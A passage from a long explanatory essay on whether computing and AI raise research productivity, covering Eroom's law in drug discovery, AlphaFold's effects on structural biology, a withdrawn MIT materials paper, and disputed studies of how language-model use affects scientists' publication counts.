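Computing power, software quality and performance all rose over time, so the percentages in the table cannot separate the contributions of hardware and software. In chess, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat. Better programs clearly contributed far more than the remaining 12% suggests.

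To defend the claim that computing power caused the improvement, Thompson and colleagues cite engineers' tests. The weather agency, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not that it accounts for most of the progress.

The evidence on proteins and oil is thinner. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power used. Two of these described versions of AlphaFold, which differed from earlier programs in method as well as in size. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies, but they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its figures looked unreliable.

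The BP figures illustrate how research gets harder. With computing power held constant, the company's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. Each tenfold increase in computing power added 43 points, so BP would have needed ten times as much every three years to keep its success rate steady. These exact numbers cannot hold for long, since a success rate that fell by 14 points a year would soon reach zero.

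### Cheaper tools and costlier drugs

Drug companies also adopted computers early, and the cost of finding a drug went up. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* estimates that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, was roughly a hundred times lower in 2010 than in 1950, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards, because computer chips had followed the opposite path. Bloom and colleagues found a slower decline, partly because they measured output per effective researcher rather than per dollar.

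Regulators approved 20 to 30 drugs a year for most of this time, so the fall in approvals per dollar came from rising spending. Meanwhile, DNA sequencing, automated chemical testing and computer-aided drug design improved greatly or became far cheaper.

Scannell gives two main reasons why better tools did not help more. First, old drugs remain available. When a drug's patent expires, its price often drops to about a tenth, and a new drug for the same illness must then compete with a cheap one that works. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where research has a poor record.

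The second reason concerns the tests that companies run before trying a drug on patients, usually on cells or animals that stand in for the disease. The most important quality of such a test is what Scannell calls its predictive validity, meaning how well its ranking of possible drugs matches their ranking in patients. Suppose a company tests 10,000 compounds, of which ten would work in people. The test passes eight of those ten, but also 1% of the useless ones. The company then sends 108 compounds to expensive human trials, and only 7% of them work. Testing 100,000 compounds would find 80 that work among 1,080, and the cost of trials per working drug would be the same. If a more accurate test passed only 0.1% of the useless compounds in the original 10,000, 18 would go to trials and eight of them would work.

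Computers and robots mostly made it cheaper to test more compounds, while the tests got worse on average. A good test leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics, and companies then have little reason to use that test again. The poor tests for unsolved diseases stay in use. Companies also have little incentive to invent better ones, because rivals can copy whatever a new test reveals. Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* applies the same argument to AI, which produces wrong answers faster when fed data from poor tests.

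The long fall in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Charles River, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers, reports 20 new drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025. Drugs per dollar have recovered only a little of the earlier hundredfold loss. Scannell credits much of the recovery to genetics, which lets companies match a drug to patients whose illness has a known genetic cause and build a good test for it. Many of those illnesses are rare, so each new drug now suits fewer patients.

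The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. General inflation could explain only part of that increase. The large companies Deloitte follows expected a return of 7.0% on their research in 2025, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for diabetes and obesity. According to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*, the 16 largest companies spent $159 billion on R&D in 2025, down from $165 billion the year before. Lower spending will raise the number of drugs per dollar for a while even if research has not improved, because this year's approvals come from trials that companies paid for years ago.

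### The size of the gains

Bloom and colleagues measured a 5.1% yearly decline in research productivity for the US economy. At that rate, a single 9% improvement like that of the Kinect specialists offsets about 20 months of decline, and the 17% gain at middle-ranked universities offsets three years. To hold research productivity steady, researchers in every field would have needed another 9% gain every 20 months, and each additional paper would have had to contain as much new knowledge as the old ones.

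Comparisons between people with and without a tool can also miss gains that reach everybody. If a connected scientist publishes a discovery, unconnected scientists can use it too, so the measured gap understates the benefit. Competition for space in journals has the opposite effect, because it widens the gap without adding knowledge. These studies cannot show which effect was larger. But the national figures already include any benefit that computers spread across the whole economy, and research productivity still fell.

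## How machine learning helps researchers search for new results

Computers let drug companies test far more compounds, but the cost of each new drug still rose. Machine learning offers a different way to save money, because a program trained on past tests can suggest which compounds are worth testing.

Much research is a search through combinations. Agrawal and colleagues borrow Romer's example of a child's chemistry set, in which ten jars allow 1,023 mixtures and 30 jars allow more than a billion. Professional chemists face more than 10^60 possible molecules, and testing each one takes time and money.

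Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate molecules, ten of which work, and can test only 100 of them. If its chemists pick 100 at random, they will find 0.1 working molecules on average. Suppose a machine learning model then ranks the molecules and places eight of the ten in its top 500. If the chemists pick their 100 at random from those 500, they will find 1.6 on average, or 16 times as many. Their chance of finding at least one rises from about 10% to 83%.

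The model in this example is not very accurate. It misses two of the working molecules, and 492 of the 500 it selects do not work. It still helps because choosing molecules at random would do much worse.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl turned this kind of search into an economic model in 2024. Researchers rank the candidates by their predicted chance of success, test their way down the list, and stop when the next test is no longer worth its cost. If a test costs $1,000 and a working molecule is worth $100,000, testing a random candidate brings in $100 on average, so nobody would begin the search. Testing one of the top 500 brings in $1,600 on average. Only two working molecules remain among the other 9,500, so each further test would bring in about $21, and the chemists stop. Better prediction can therefore increase the number of experiments, in this case from none to 500.

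A 2026 chapter simplifies the search by assuming that every candidate the AI model proposes has the same chance of success. At a chance of 0.1%, researchers need 1,000 tests on average to find one that works, and at 1.6% they need about 63. Because the chapter's equation multiplies the stages of research together, this gain at the design stage makes the whole project 16 times as productive. That follows only because the chapter assumes that the number of scientists a team needs depends entirely on how many tests they have to run, although real scientists do a lot besides testing.

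The chapter also distinguishes ideas from designs. Robson's idea for metal-organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny cavities, combined the structure of diamond with the attraction between metal ions and molecules, and it won him a share of the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The idea made a vast number of frameworks possible, and choosing among them is a design problem. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more with designs, where researchers usually have data on earlier attempts, than with ideas, where they often don't.

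A ranking of designs is also only as reliable as the data behind it. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to build a model that screens metal-organic frameworks for ones that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics doubted that the suggested materials would bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had not set out to identify new materials conclusively. Screening worked better for researchers at McMaster University and MIT, who used it to find abaucin, a candidate antibiotic against a dangerous hospital bacterium.

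### Why protein structure suited the method

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, looks for problems with too many combinations to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. Predicting protein structure met all three criteria.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape helps determine what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). As a result, biologists know the chains of hundreds of millions of proteins but have found the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand by experiment. A computer can't check every possible shape, since even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them.

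One source of the data was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since the 1970s. Since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish. The archive now covers about 130,000 different proteins. DNA sequencing was a second source, because comparing the sequences of related proteins across many species gives clues about which amino acids end up close together.

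CASP, a competition that began in 1994, measures how well programs predict the shapes of proteins. Every two years its organisers collect shapes that experimenters have found but not yet released, so that entrants cannot fit their programs to the answers. Entrants predict the shapes, and the organisers score the predictions out of 100. Assessors treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment. The winners' average rarely passed 40 up to 2016, but AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 almost 90 in 2020.

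Drug discovery has enough combinations but lacks such a quick test, since the result that matters most is whether patients get better.

### What AlphaFold changed

Google DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code and the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and more than 200 million predictions a year later. Determining 200 million structures by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $20 trillion. But nobody would have paid for most of those experiments, so counting structures would greatly overstate the gain in research productivity. How biologists used the predictions is a better measure of their value.

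Scientists deposited experimental protein structures at nearly the same pace after AlphaFold's release as before it, according to Hill and Stein's count of deposits from 2017 to early 2024. Many of the later deposits came from new projects rather than unfinished old ones. Structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, but experiments also provide information that predictions lack. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while an experiment can find the shape the protein takes with a particular drug attached. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which AlphaFold misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids it had positioned with very high confidence.

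Scientists also used the predictions to make experiments easier. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the resulting pattern. This is much quicker if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, scientists used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the starting shapes for these unusual proteins came from AlphaFold.

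Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, seem to disagree about the number of experiments. They found that researchers who build on AlphaFold 2 submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable structural biologists. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, had support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept control of the methods and the report. They compared researchers by what they cite, and found much smaller gains in published papers:

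| Outcome | Papers that build on AlphaFold 2 | Researchers who do | Laboratories that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | – | +2.5% | +5.1%, marginally significant |
| Citations | +28.9% | +8% | +10.4% |
| Likelihood of work on disease | No clear difference | +9.3% | +5.0% |
| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Both findings about experiments can be right. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If the scientists behind those structures deposited 45% more than they otherwise would have, the world total would be only about 7% higher, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. The 45% could also be too high, because productive laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold,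 a possibility that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge they cannot rule out. Researchers who built on other leading methods in structural biology had gains in publications similar to those of AlphaFold users.

Researchers' choice of proteins changed more clearly. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2 and stopped falling afterwards. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. This is evidence against the common worry that AI narrows research towards questions with plenty of data.

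Their explanation is that a tool draws researchers towards the projects where it raises the chance of success most. If a prediction raises that chance from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 20% to 40% for an obscure one, the familiar protein is still the safer choice, but some researchers will switch to the obscure one because its chance of success has doubled. A tool that helped only with familiar proteins would draw researchers towards those instead.

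Biologists outside structural biology also turned to neglected proteins. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known shape before AlphaFold with proteins whose shapes were already known, for which a prediction added little. The number of papers about the first group, excluding those that report structures, rose by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. Because these figures are relative, part of the rise may come from biologists switching proteins rather than doing more research.

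One of those biologists was Andrea Pauli, who had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction of the shape of an obscure protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it formed a complex with two other sperm proteins. They confirmed this by experiment and published the result in 2024.

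There is less sign of new medicines so far. Hill and Stein found no detectable rise in published tests of drug-like molecules on the newly predicted proteins, although their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many such tests private. They suspect that biologists first need to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite work that builds on AlphaFold 2, but patents were also more likely to cite work that builds on other leading methods. By March 2025 they could link only 267 clinical articles directly to AlphaFold 2's core papers, and much more work is needed to get from a citation in a clinical article to a treatment.

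### Who can use the tools

AlphaFold's predictions are free, but using them well takes skill. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model a workforce in which only some people, the experts, know how to use AI. Better technology makes AI useful for more tasks, but only experts can use it, so the gain from each improvement grows with their share of the workforce.

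As a simplified example, suppose 100 scientists each complete one task a day and a project consists of ten equal tasks, so they finish ten projects a day. A new tool then lets AI experts do two of the ten tasks twice as fast. A better version later lets them do four of the tasks twice as fast.

| AI experts among 100 scientists | Projects a day, tool covers two tasks | Projects a day, tool covers four tasks |
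|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 40 | 11.1 | 12.5 |

The better tool adds nothing when there are ten experts, because they are already using AI all day, but it raises output by another 12.5% when there are 40. Agrawal and colleagues also expect experts' wages to rise relative to everyone else's when AI improves, and training more experts reduces this inequality as well as raising output.

In another version of the model, everyone can use AI but people differ in their other skills. Total output then depends heavily on the tasks with the fewest people. Agrawal and colleagues measure this effect with the geometric mean of the number of people doing each task. If 100 scientists split evenly between designing materials and making them, the mean is 50. If AI draws people into design until 90 work there and only 10 make materials, the mean falls to 30. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that materials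 science is heading this way, with plenty of designs and too few people to make and test them.

These models are theoretical, and there is little evidence on how AI affects scientists of different ability. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold and that adoption widened the citation gap between them and their colleagues.

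### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In late 2024 a much more dramatic result seemed to settle the matter. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper on what happened when a company with more than 1,000 researchers gave them an AI tool that proposed new materials. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), researchers with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. The best researchers reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing bad suggestions.

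Nature, The Atlantic and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper. According to Futurism, Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic". He and his colleague David Autor later came to doubt its validity and raised their concerns with the university, which held a confidential review.

In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not disclose what the review had found, citing student privacy law. Toner-Rodgers had by then left the university. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science, although no journal had published it.

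People had used the paper to support three arguments. It seemed to show that ranking candidates by machine works in an industrial laboratory and leads to new products, which the AlphaFold studies do not show. It also seemed to show that AI rewards scientists with good judgment, because the best ones could tell promising suggestions from useless ones. And it gave people who expected AI to speed up economic growth a large, precise figure for its effect on invention. The Wall Street Journal built an article about AI's effect on workers around the paper, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) described on his blog.

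All three arguments may still be true, but they now need other evidence. No estimate of AI's effect on research should include the 44% figure, and readers should check older estimates for it.

### Spending more on computers

AI models need computing power, so laboratories that rely on them spend a larger share of their money on machines. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated how much larger that share is, using data on the accuracy of 151 image-recognition models from 2012 to 2021 and the computing power their developers used. The study also estimated each research team's skill from its members' publication records.

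In their main estimates, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. In their model, the efficient choice for a laboratory is to divide its budget between computing and skill in the same proportions, which means spending a little over a third on computing. Across all their estimates, that share ranges from 29% to 44%. By comparison, American science and engineering fields typically spend 3% to 20% of their research money on equipment.

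This matters for growth because a country can build computers much faster than it can raise and train scientists. Separating computing power, C, from the knowledge production function, so that S counts only people, gives

g = θ · C^κ · S^λ · A^(−β)

where κ measures how much computing power contributes. For growth to stay steady, the growth of C and S must make up for the increasing difficulty of research. The number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n. Computing power grows with the whole economy, at n + g, because a richer economy buys more computers. Steady growth therefore requires κ(n + g) + λn = βg, which gives

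g = n · (κ + λ) / (β − κ)

Suppose the population grows by 1% a year, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. If κ is 0.04, which means laboratories spend about a tenth of their money on equipment, technology grows by just under 1% a year. If κ is 0.22, which means they spend about 35%, it grows by 2.2%. Besiroglu and colleagues project growth of 2.1% to 2.4% if all American research becomes as dependent on computing as image recognition, compared with an average of 1.2% since 1948. Unlike a tool that raises θ once, a higher κ speeds up growth permanently, because faster growth pays for more computers, which speed up research again.

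The gain depends heavily on β. At β = 3, just under Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, the same shift to computing raises growth only from about 0.15% to 0.22% a year. The projection also rests on research into AI models, a field with plenty of data and clear scores. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the techniques carry over to other fields, but they did not study biologists or chemists who use AI.

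Under the paper's assumptions, if research keeps its share of the economy, the shift to computing leaves research productivity more than twice as high as it would otherwise have been. But productivity still falls by 1% a year, as fast as the number of effective researchers grows.

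## Whether researchers who use language models publish more

AlphaFold helps only with proteins, but nearly all researchers have to write papers. A large language model can draft and polish the text, and anyone with an internet connection has been able to use one since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers who use these models should therefore publish more. Economists have found this hard to check because they rarely know who uses a model. Most have inferred it from the wording of the same papers they were counting, which can make the models appear to raise output even when they don't.

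### Gains of 36% to 60%

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three archives: arXiv, mainly for mathematics, physics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

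To find out which papers had a model's help, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. Comparing a new abstract with both counts gave an estimate of how much of it came from a model. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, they classified the paper as written with a model's help.

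The study followed 168,553 authors month by month from January 2022 and counted an author as an adopter from the month of his or her first flagged paper. It compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers, and left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing fast anyway. After adoption, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, relative to the comparison group.

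The gains were largest among authors who probably found writing in English hardest. On bioRxiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89.3% more preprints, compared with 40.0% more for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

Kusumegi and colleagues also scored the complexity of the preprints' writing by the length of sentences and words, and checked which preprints were later published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they had no flag, but less likely if they were flagged. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Dense, precise prose used to be weak evidence that the author had mastered the subject, but anyone can now produce it with a model. Editors who still use it as a shortcut will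 tend to favour the wrong papers, and the number of such papers is growing.

Adopters also cited 11.9% more books and slightly newer, less famous papers. This fits the idea that language models ease the burden of knowledge by helping researchers find work they would otherwise have missed.

### The month before the first flag

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how Kusumegi and colleagues date adoption. If the detector flags each paper with a probability of 30%, a month in which an author posts three papers has a 66% chance of containing a flagged paper, compared with 30% for a month with one. The month of adoption therefore tends to be unusually busy. Kusumegi and colleagues had left that month out of their chart, and when Renault and colleagues put it back, the chart showed a jump in output.

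The month before adoption causes more trouble because it cannot contain a flagged paper. If it did, adoption would have been dated earlier. Suppose an author always averages one paper a month, gets no benefit from a model, and has 30% of papers flagged. A month before adoption can contain only unflagged papers, so it averages 0.7. The adoption month averages about 1.9. Later months can contain both kinds, so they average 1. Output appears to rise from 0.7 to 1, a gain of 43%, although the author has done nothing differently.

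In general, if p is the chance of a flag and papers arrive at random at a steady average rate, the false gain is

1 / (1 − p) − 1

This bias does not depend on how productive the author is. Comparing adopters with authors who never get a flag does not remove it, because those authors have no flagged papers in any month, so their output stays level while the adopters' seems to jump. A perfect detector would not remove it either. Even if models wrote 30% of papers, the month before an author's first such paper would still contain none of them.

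Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors who gained nothing from language models. When they dated adoption from an author's first flagged paper, a standard statistical test found a positive effect 99.8% of the time. When they dated it from a random month, the test found a positive effect 4.9% of the time, about what chance alone produces.

They then rebuilt the study from arXiv's public records and replaced the detector with rules unrelated to language models. The original method measures effects in logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.36 means a gain of 43%.

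| What gets a paper flagged | Average effect after the first flag | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 | 45% |
| Chance | 0.30 | 35% |
| The LLM detector, applied to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

Authors seem to become 45% more productive once they have used the word "data", "paper" or "find". The effect of random flags also grew with their frequency, from 0.16 when 10% of papers were flagged to 0.31 at 20% and 0.44 at 30%. These effects are slightly larger than the formula predicts, probably because real authors post papers in bursts, which leaves even fewer papers in the months without flags.

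Renault and colleagues argue that a rise in output after the first flag is not evidence of a gain, because it would appear even without one. They do not claim that language models leave output unchanged, nor do they estimate how much of the original gain is real. The critique has since appeared in PNAS, according to RITM, the economics laboratory at Paris-Saclay where Renault works.

### What survives the correction

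The original team replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the flaw is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They point out that their detector flags only 14.7% of papers, which by the formula produces a false gain of 17%, well short of the 43% in the example.

They also object to the placebos. If models do raise output, adopters write more papers and so receive more random flags, which means the placebo estimates include some of the real effect. In their data, adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among authors with placebo flags as chance would predict. This is a fair objection to the placebos, but it does not apply to the simulation, in which there was no real effect.

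The more useful part of the reply is a set of new estimates:

- Random flags at the detector's own rate of 14.7% left a gap of 0.119, so the measured gain was about 13% higher than the flaw alone would produce.
- Authors with a flagged paper in 2023 posted 17.3% more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Neither period includes the month before a first flag. The same comparison in the years before ChatGPT showed a fall of 0.9%.
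- Adopters gained about 7% relative to a group that included authors whose first flag came later. This group has the same artificially quiet month, so the distortion cancels out. Kusumegi and colleagues treat 7% as a minimum, since the future adopters in the comparison group also gain once they start using a model.

With a stricter threshold for flagging, the first two figures rise to about 20% and 25%. All the new estimates are below the smallest of the three original gains.

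None of them shows that the models caused the increase, and Kusumegi and colleagues say so. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no control group, so it counts any general rise in posting as a gain. People also choose when to start using a model and, like the researchers who took up motion sensing after Kinect, may do so during a productive spell. The 7% figure is a minimum only if such differences don't matter.

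As independent support, the reply cites *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study of the management journal that published it. Its evidence is about manuscripts submitted, not papers published. According to Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, submissions to the journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of AI-generated text, and editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers.

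Randomly assigning help avoids the problem that researchers who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly assigned LLM feedback on 31,000 preprints and found that it made authors more likely to revise them.

### How many papers have a model's help

The flagging rate is also a rough estimate of how many papers researchers wrote with the help of language models. It is 14.7% at the usual threshold and 5.4% at the stricter one, which requires that more than half of the abstract look machine-written.

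Some of the flags are false alarms. The detector found "adopters" in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Judging by the results for random flags, an effect of 0.11 corresponds to a flag on about 7% of papers, so a large part of the 14.7% could be noise. The detector also misses people who edit the model's text heavily, and it covers only the abstract.

*AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that after ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-generated sentences in the same author's papers rose by about 6.6 percentage points outside English-speaking countries and 4.6 points within them.

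Word counts show how quickly such methods go out of date. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the full text of 2.5 million papers for words whose use changed abruptly after 2022. Of 14,484 words, 796 surged, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". "Delve", a well-known sign of chatbot writing, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, as companies updated their models and authors learned to avoid it. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 will miss more and more of what newer models write. These estimates cover 2023 to 2025, and the true share is presumably higher now.

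Bekkerman and colleagues also found that the surge words became more common at the same rate in abstracts and in the body of papers, so authors are not polishing only their abstracts.

### Social and behavioural scientists

The largest gains appear in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025), a study of economists, psychologists and other social scientists. The study began with 65 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots and kept the 12 whose use at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. It counted researchers as AI-assisted writers if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022.

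They matched each of 53,709 such writers with a researcher in the same field who had a similar career and had published about as much in every year before ChatGPT. The writers then published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. In a January 2026 article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch had given lower figures from an earlier version of the analysis, 15% for 2023 and 36% for 2024.

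The average researcher in the matched sample published only 0.64 papers in 2022, so a 72% gain is about half a paper a year. These papers had passed peer review, unlike preprints, and appeared in journals of about the same standing as before. The gain was 97% in countries whose languages are far from English and 57% in English-speaking ones.

This design has no adoption date, so it has no artificially quiet month before one, but it still uses the papers it counts to decide who uses a model. Suppose a group of researchers all published the same amount before 2023 and never used any of the 12 words. Afterwards half of them publish one paper and half publish three, for reasons unrelated to AI, and each abstract has a 20% chance of containing one of the words. Then 20% of those with one paper will count as AI-assisted writers, as will 49% of those with three. The supposed AI writers average 2.42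 papers and the others 1.78, a 36% gap that has nothing to do with AI. Matching researchers on what they published before 2023 cannot remove this gap, because it comes from what they published later.

The same mechanism could widen the gap over time. The 12 words became more common every year, so a paper from 2025 was more likely to contain one than a paper from 2023. Many of these researchers publish nothing in a given year, and those who happened to publish in 2025 were more likely to be classed as AI-assisted. This may explain some of the rise from 19% to 72%, although wider use of better models would also produce a rise.

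Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who publish more also provide more text to classify, which could bias their estimate upwards. They note that the same problem affects the work of Kusumegi and colleagues and a study of AI tools in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues. They tried several other ways of classifying people, and the gain for 2025 fell to 52% when they used only papers with a single author. They also found that the vocabulary of the supposed AI writers was almost as varied as that of their matches in 2022, but about 10% more varied by 2025. This is good evidence that many of them use a model, but it does not show that the model is why they publish more. None of the checks replaces the 12 words with neutral ones, the test that exposed the problem in the preprint study.

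It would be better to look for signs of a model in text other than the papers themselves. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) does this with the descriptions of US research grants that began in 2023 and 2024, and counts the papers that came out of each grant. Grants from the National Institutes of Health whose descriptions showed more LLM use led to more papers, though the extra papers were mostly not highly cited. This increase was smaller than the large gains in other studies. There was no detectable relationship for National Science Foundation grants. A grant description is an imperfect guide to how somebody writes papers two years later, which would tend to hide a real effect, but publishing more cannot change the description.

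### The total number of papers

If language models made most researchers much more productive, the total number of papers should be growing faster. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined the records of almost every paper posted on arXiv over about 20 years, along with the full text of some 70,000. The number of papers in the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, had more than quadrupled in recent years, while other fields had sped up only slightly. More than 40% of the computer science papers in the sample mentioned language models, and Brand suggested that the models' main effect on open research so far might be more research about language models.

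Brand also found that the number of papers per person rose steeply among people who had posted on arXiv before 2020, but stayed flat when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The rise therefore came mostly from larger teams. Larger teams could also account for some of the gain that Kusumegi and colleagues found, because they counted every preprint in full for each of its authors. Ding and colleagues did the same in their study of BITNET. Larger teams cannot explain all of the gain among social scientists, since the supposed AI writers also published 36% more single-author papers in 2025.

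The numbers of figures, tables and theorems per paper also stayed about the same. Brand had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, review 4,800 proofs, and the share with errors was, if anything, higher in 2025 than before. Some of the errors were algebra slips that a language model could have caught, so many authors were apparently not using one to check their work.

Other counts up to then were similar. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found that the number of machine learning papers grew by 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. Among the archives of economics papers, growth clearly sped up only at SSRN. Bekkerman and colleagues found faster growth after 2022 in computer science and physics but hardly any change in mathematics outside Asia. The number of papers in the health and life sciences jumped in 2023, but it had slumped the year before, probably because of the pandemic.

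The newest figures are harder to reconcile with a slight acceleration. 闻乐 (2026) reports on the Chinese technology site QbitAI that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for eight years, then by 40% a year for two. Submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold in those two years. Because total submissions almost exactly doubled, those to the other categories together must have slightly less than doubled, which is still far faster growth than before. Much of this increase came after the periods covered by studies of individual authors. Kusumegi and colleagues' data stop in June 2024, and the models available now are much better than GPT-3.5.

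Some of the extra submissions add little research. The archive's staff complain of "thin" papers with a narrow scope and of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one project into several papers. An author who splits one study into three papers triples their output on every measure of papers per person, including those that divide credit among co-authors.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that moderators were struggling to keep up. Even so, 42,000 new papers arrived in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

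## Whether more papers mean more knowledge

When a researcher doubles her output with a new tool, the extra papers add to knowledge only if they contain something that nobody else was about to find. The largest comparison of AI's benefits to individual scientists and to their fields covers AI as a research method, such as a program that classifies medical scans, and mostly concerns the decades before chatbots.

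### What AI users gain

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods rather than apply them. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

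To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on titles and abstracts from AI journals and conferences and on a random sample of other papers. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand, with three experts for each paper. BERT scored 0.875 against their labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total. Most of these used established techniques, such as neural networks that recognise images.

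Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, AI users averaged 183 citations a year and non-users 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after 7.3 years, and those who did not after 8.7. AI papers also had smaller teams, with 5.6 authors instead of 6.9, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

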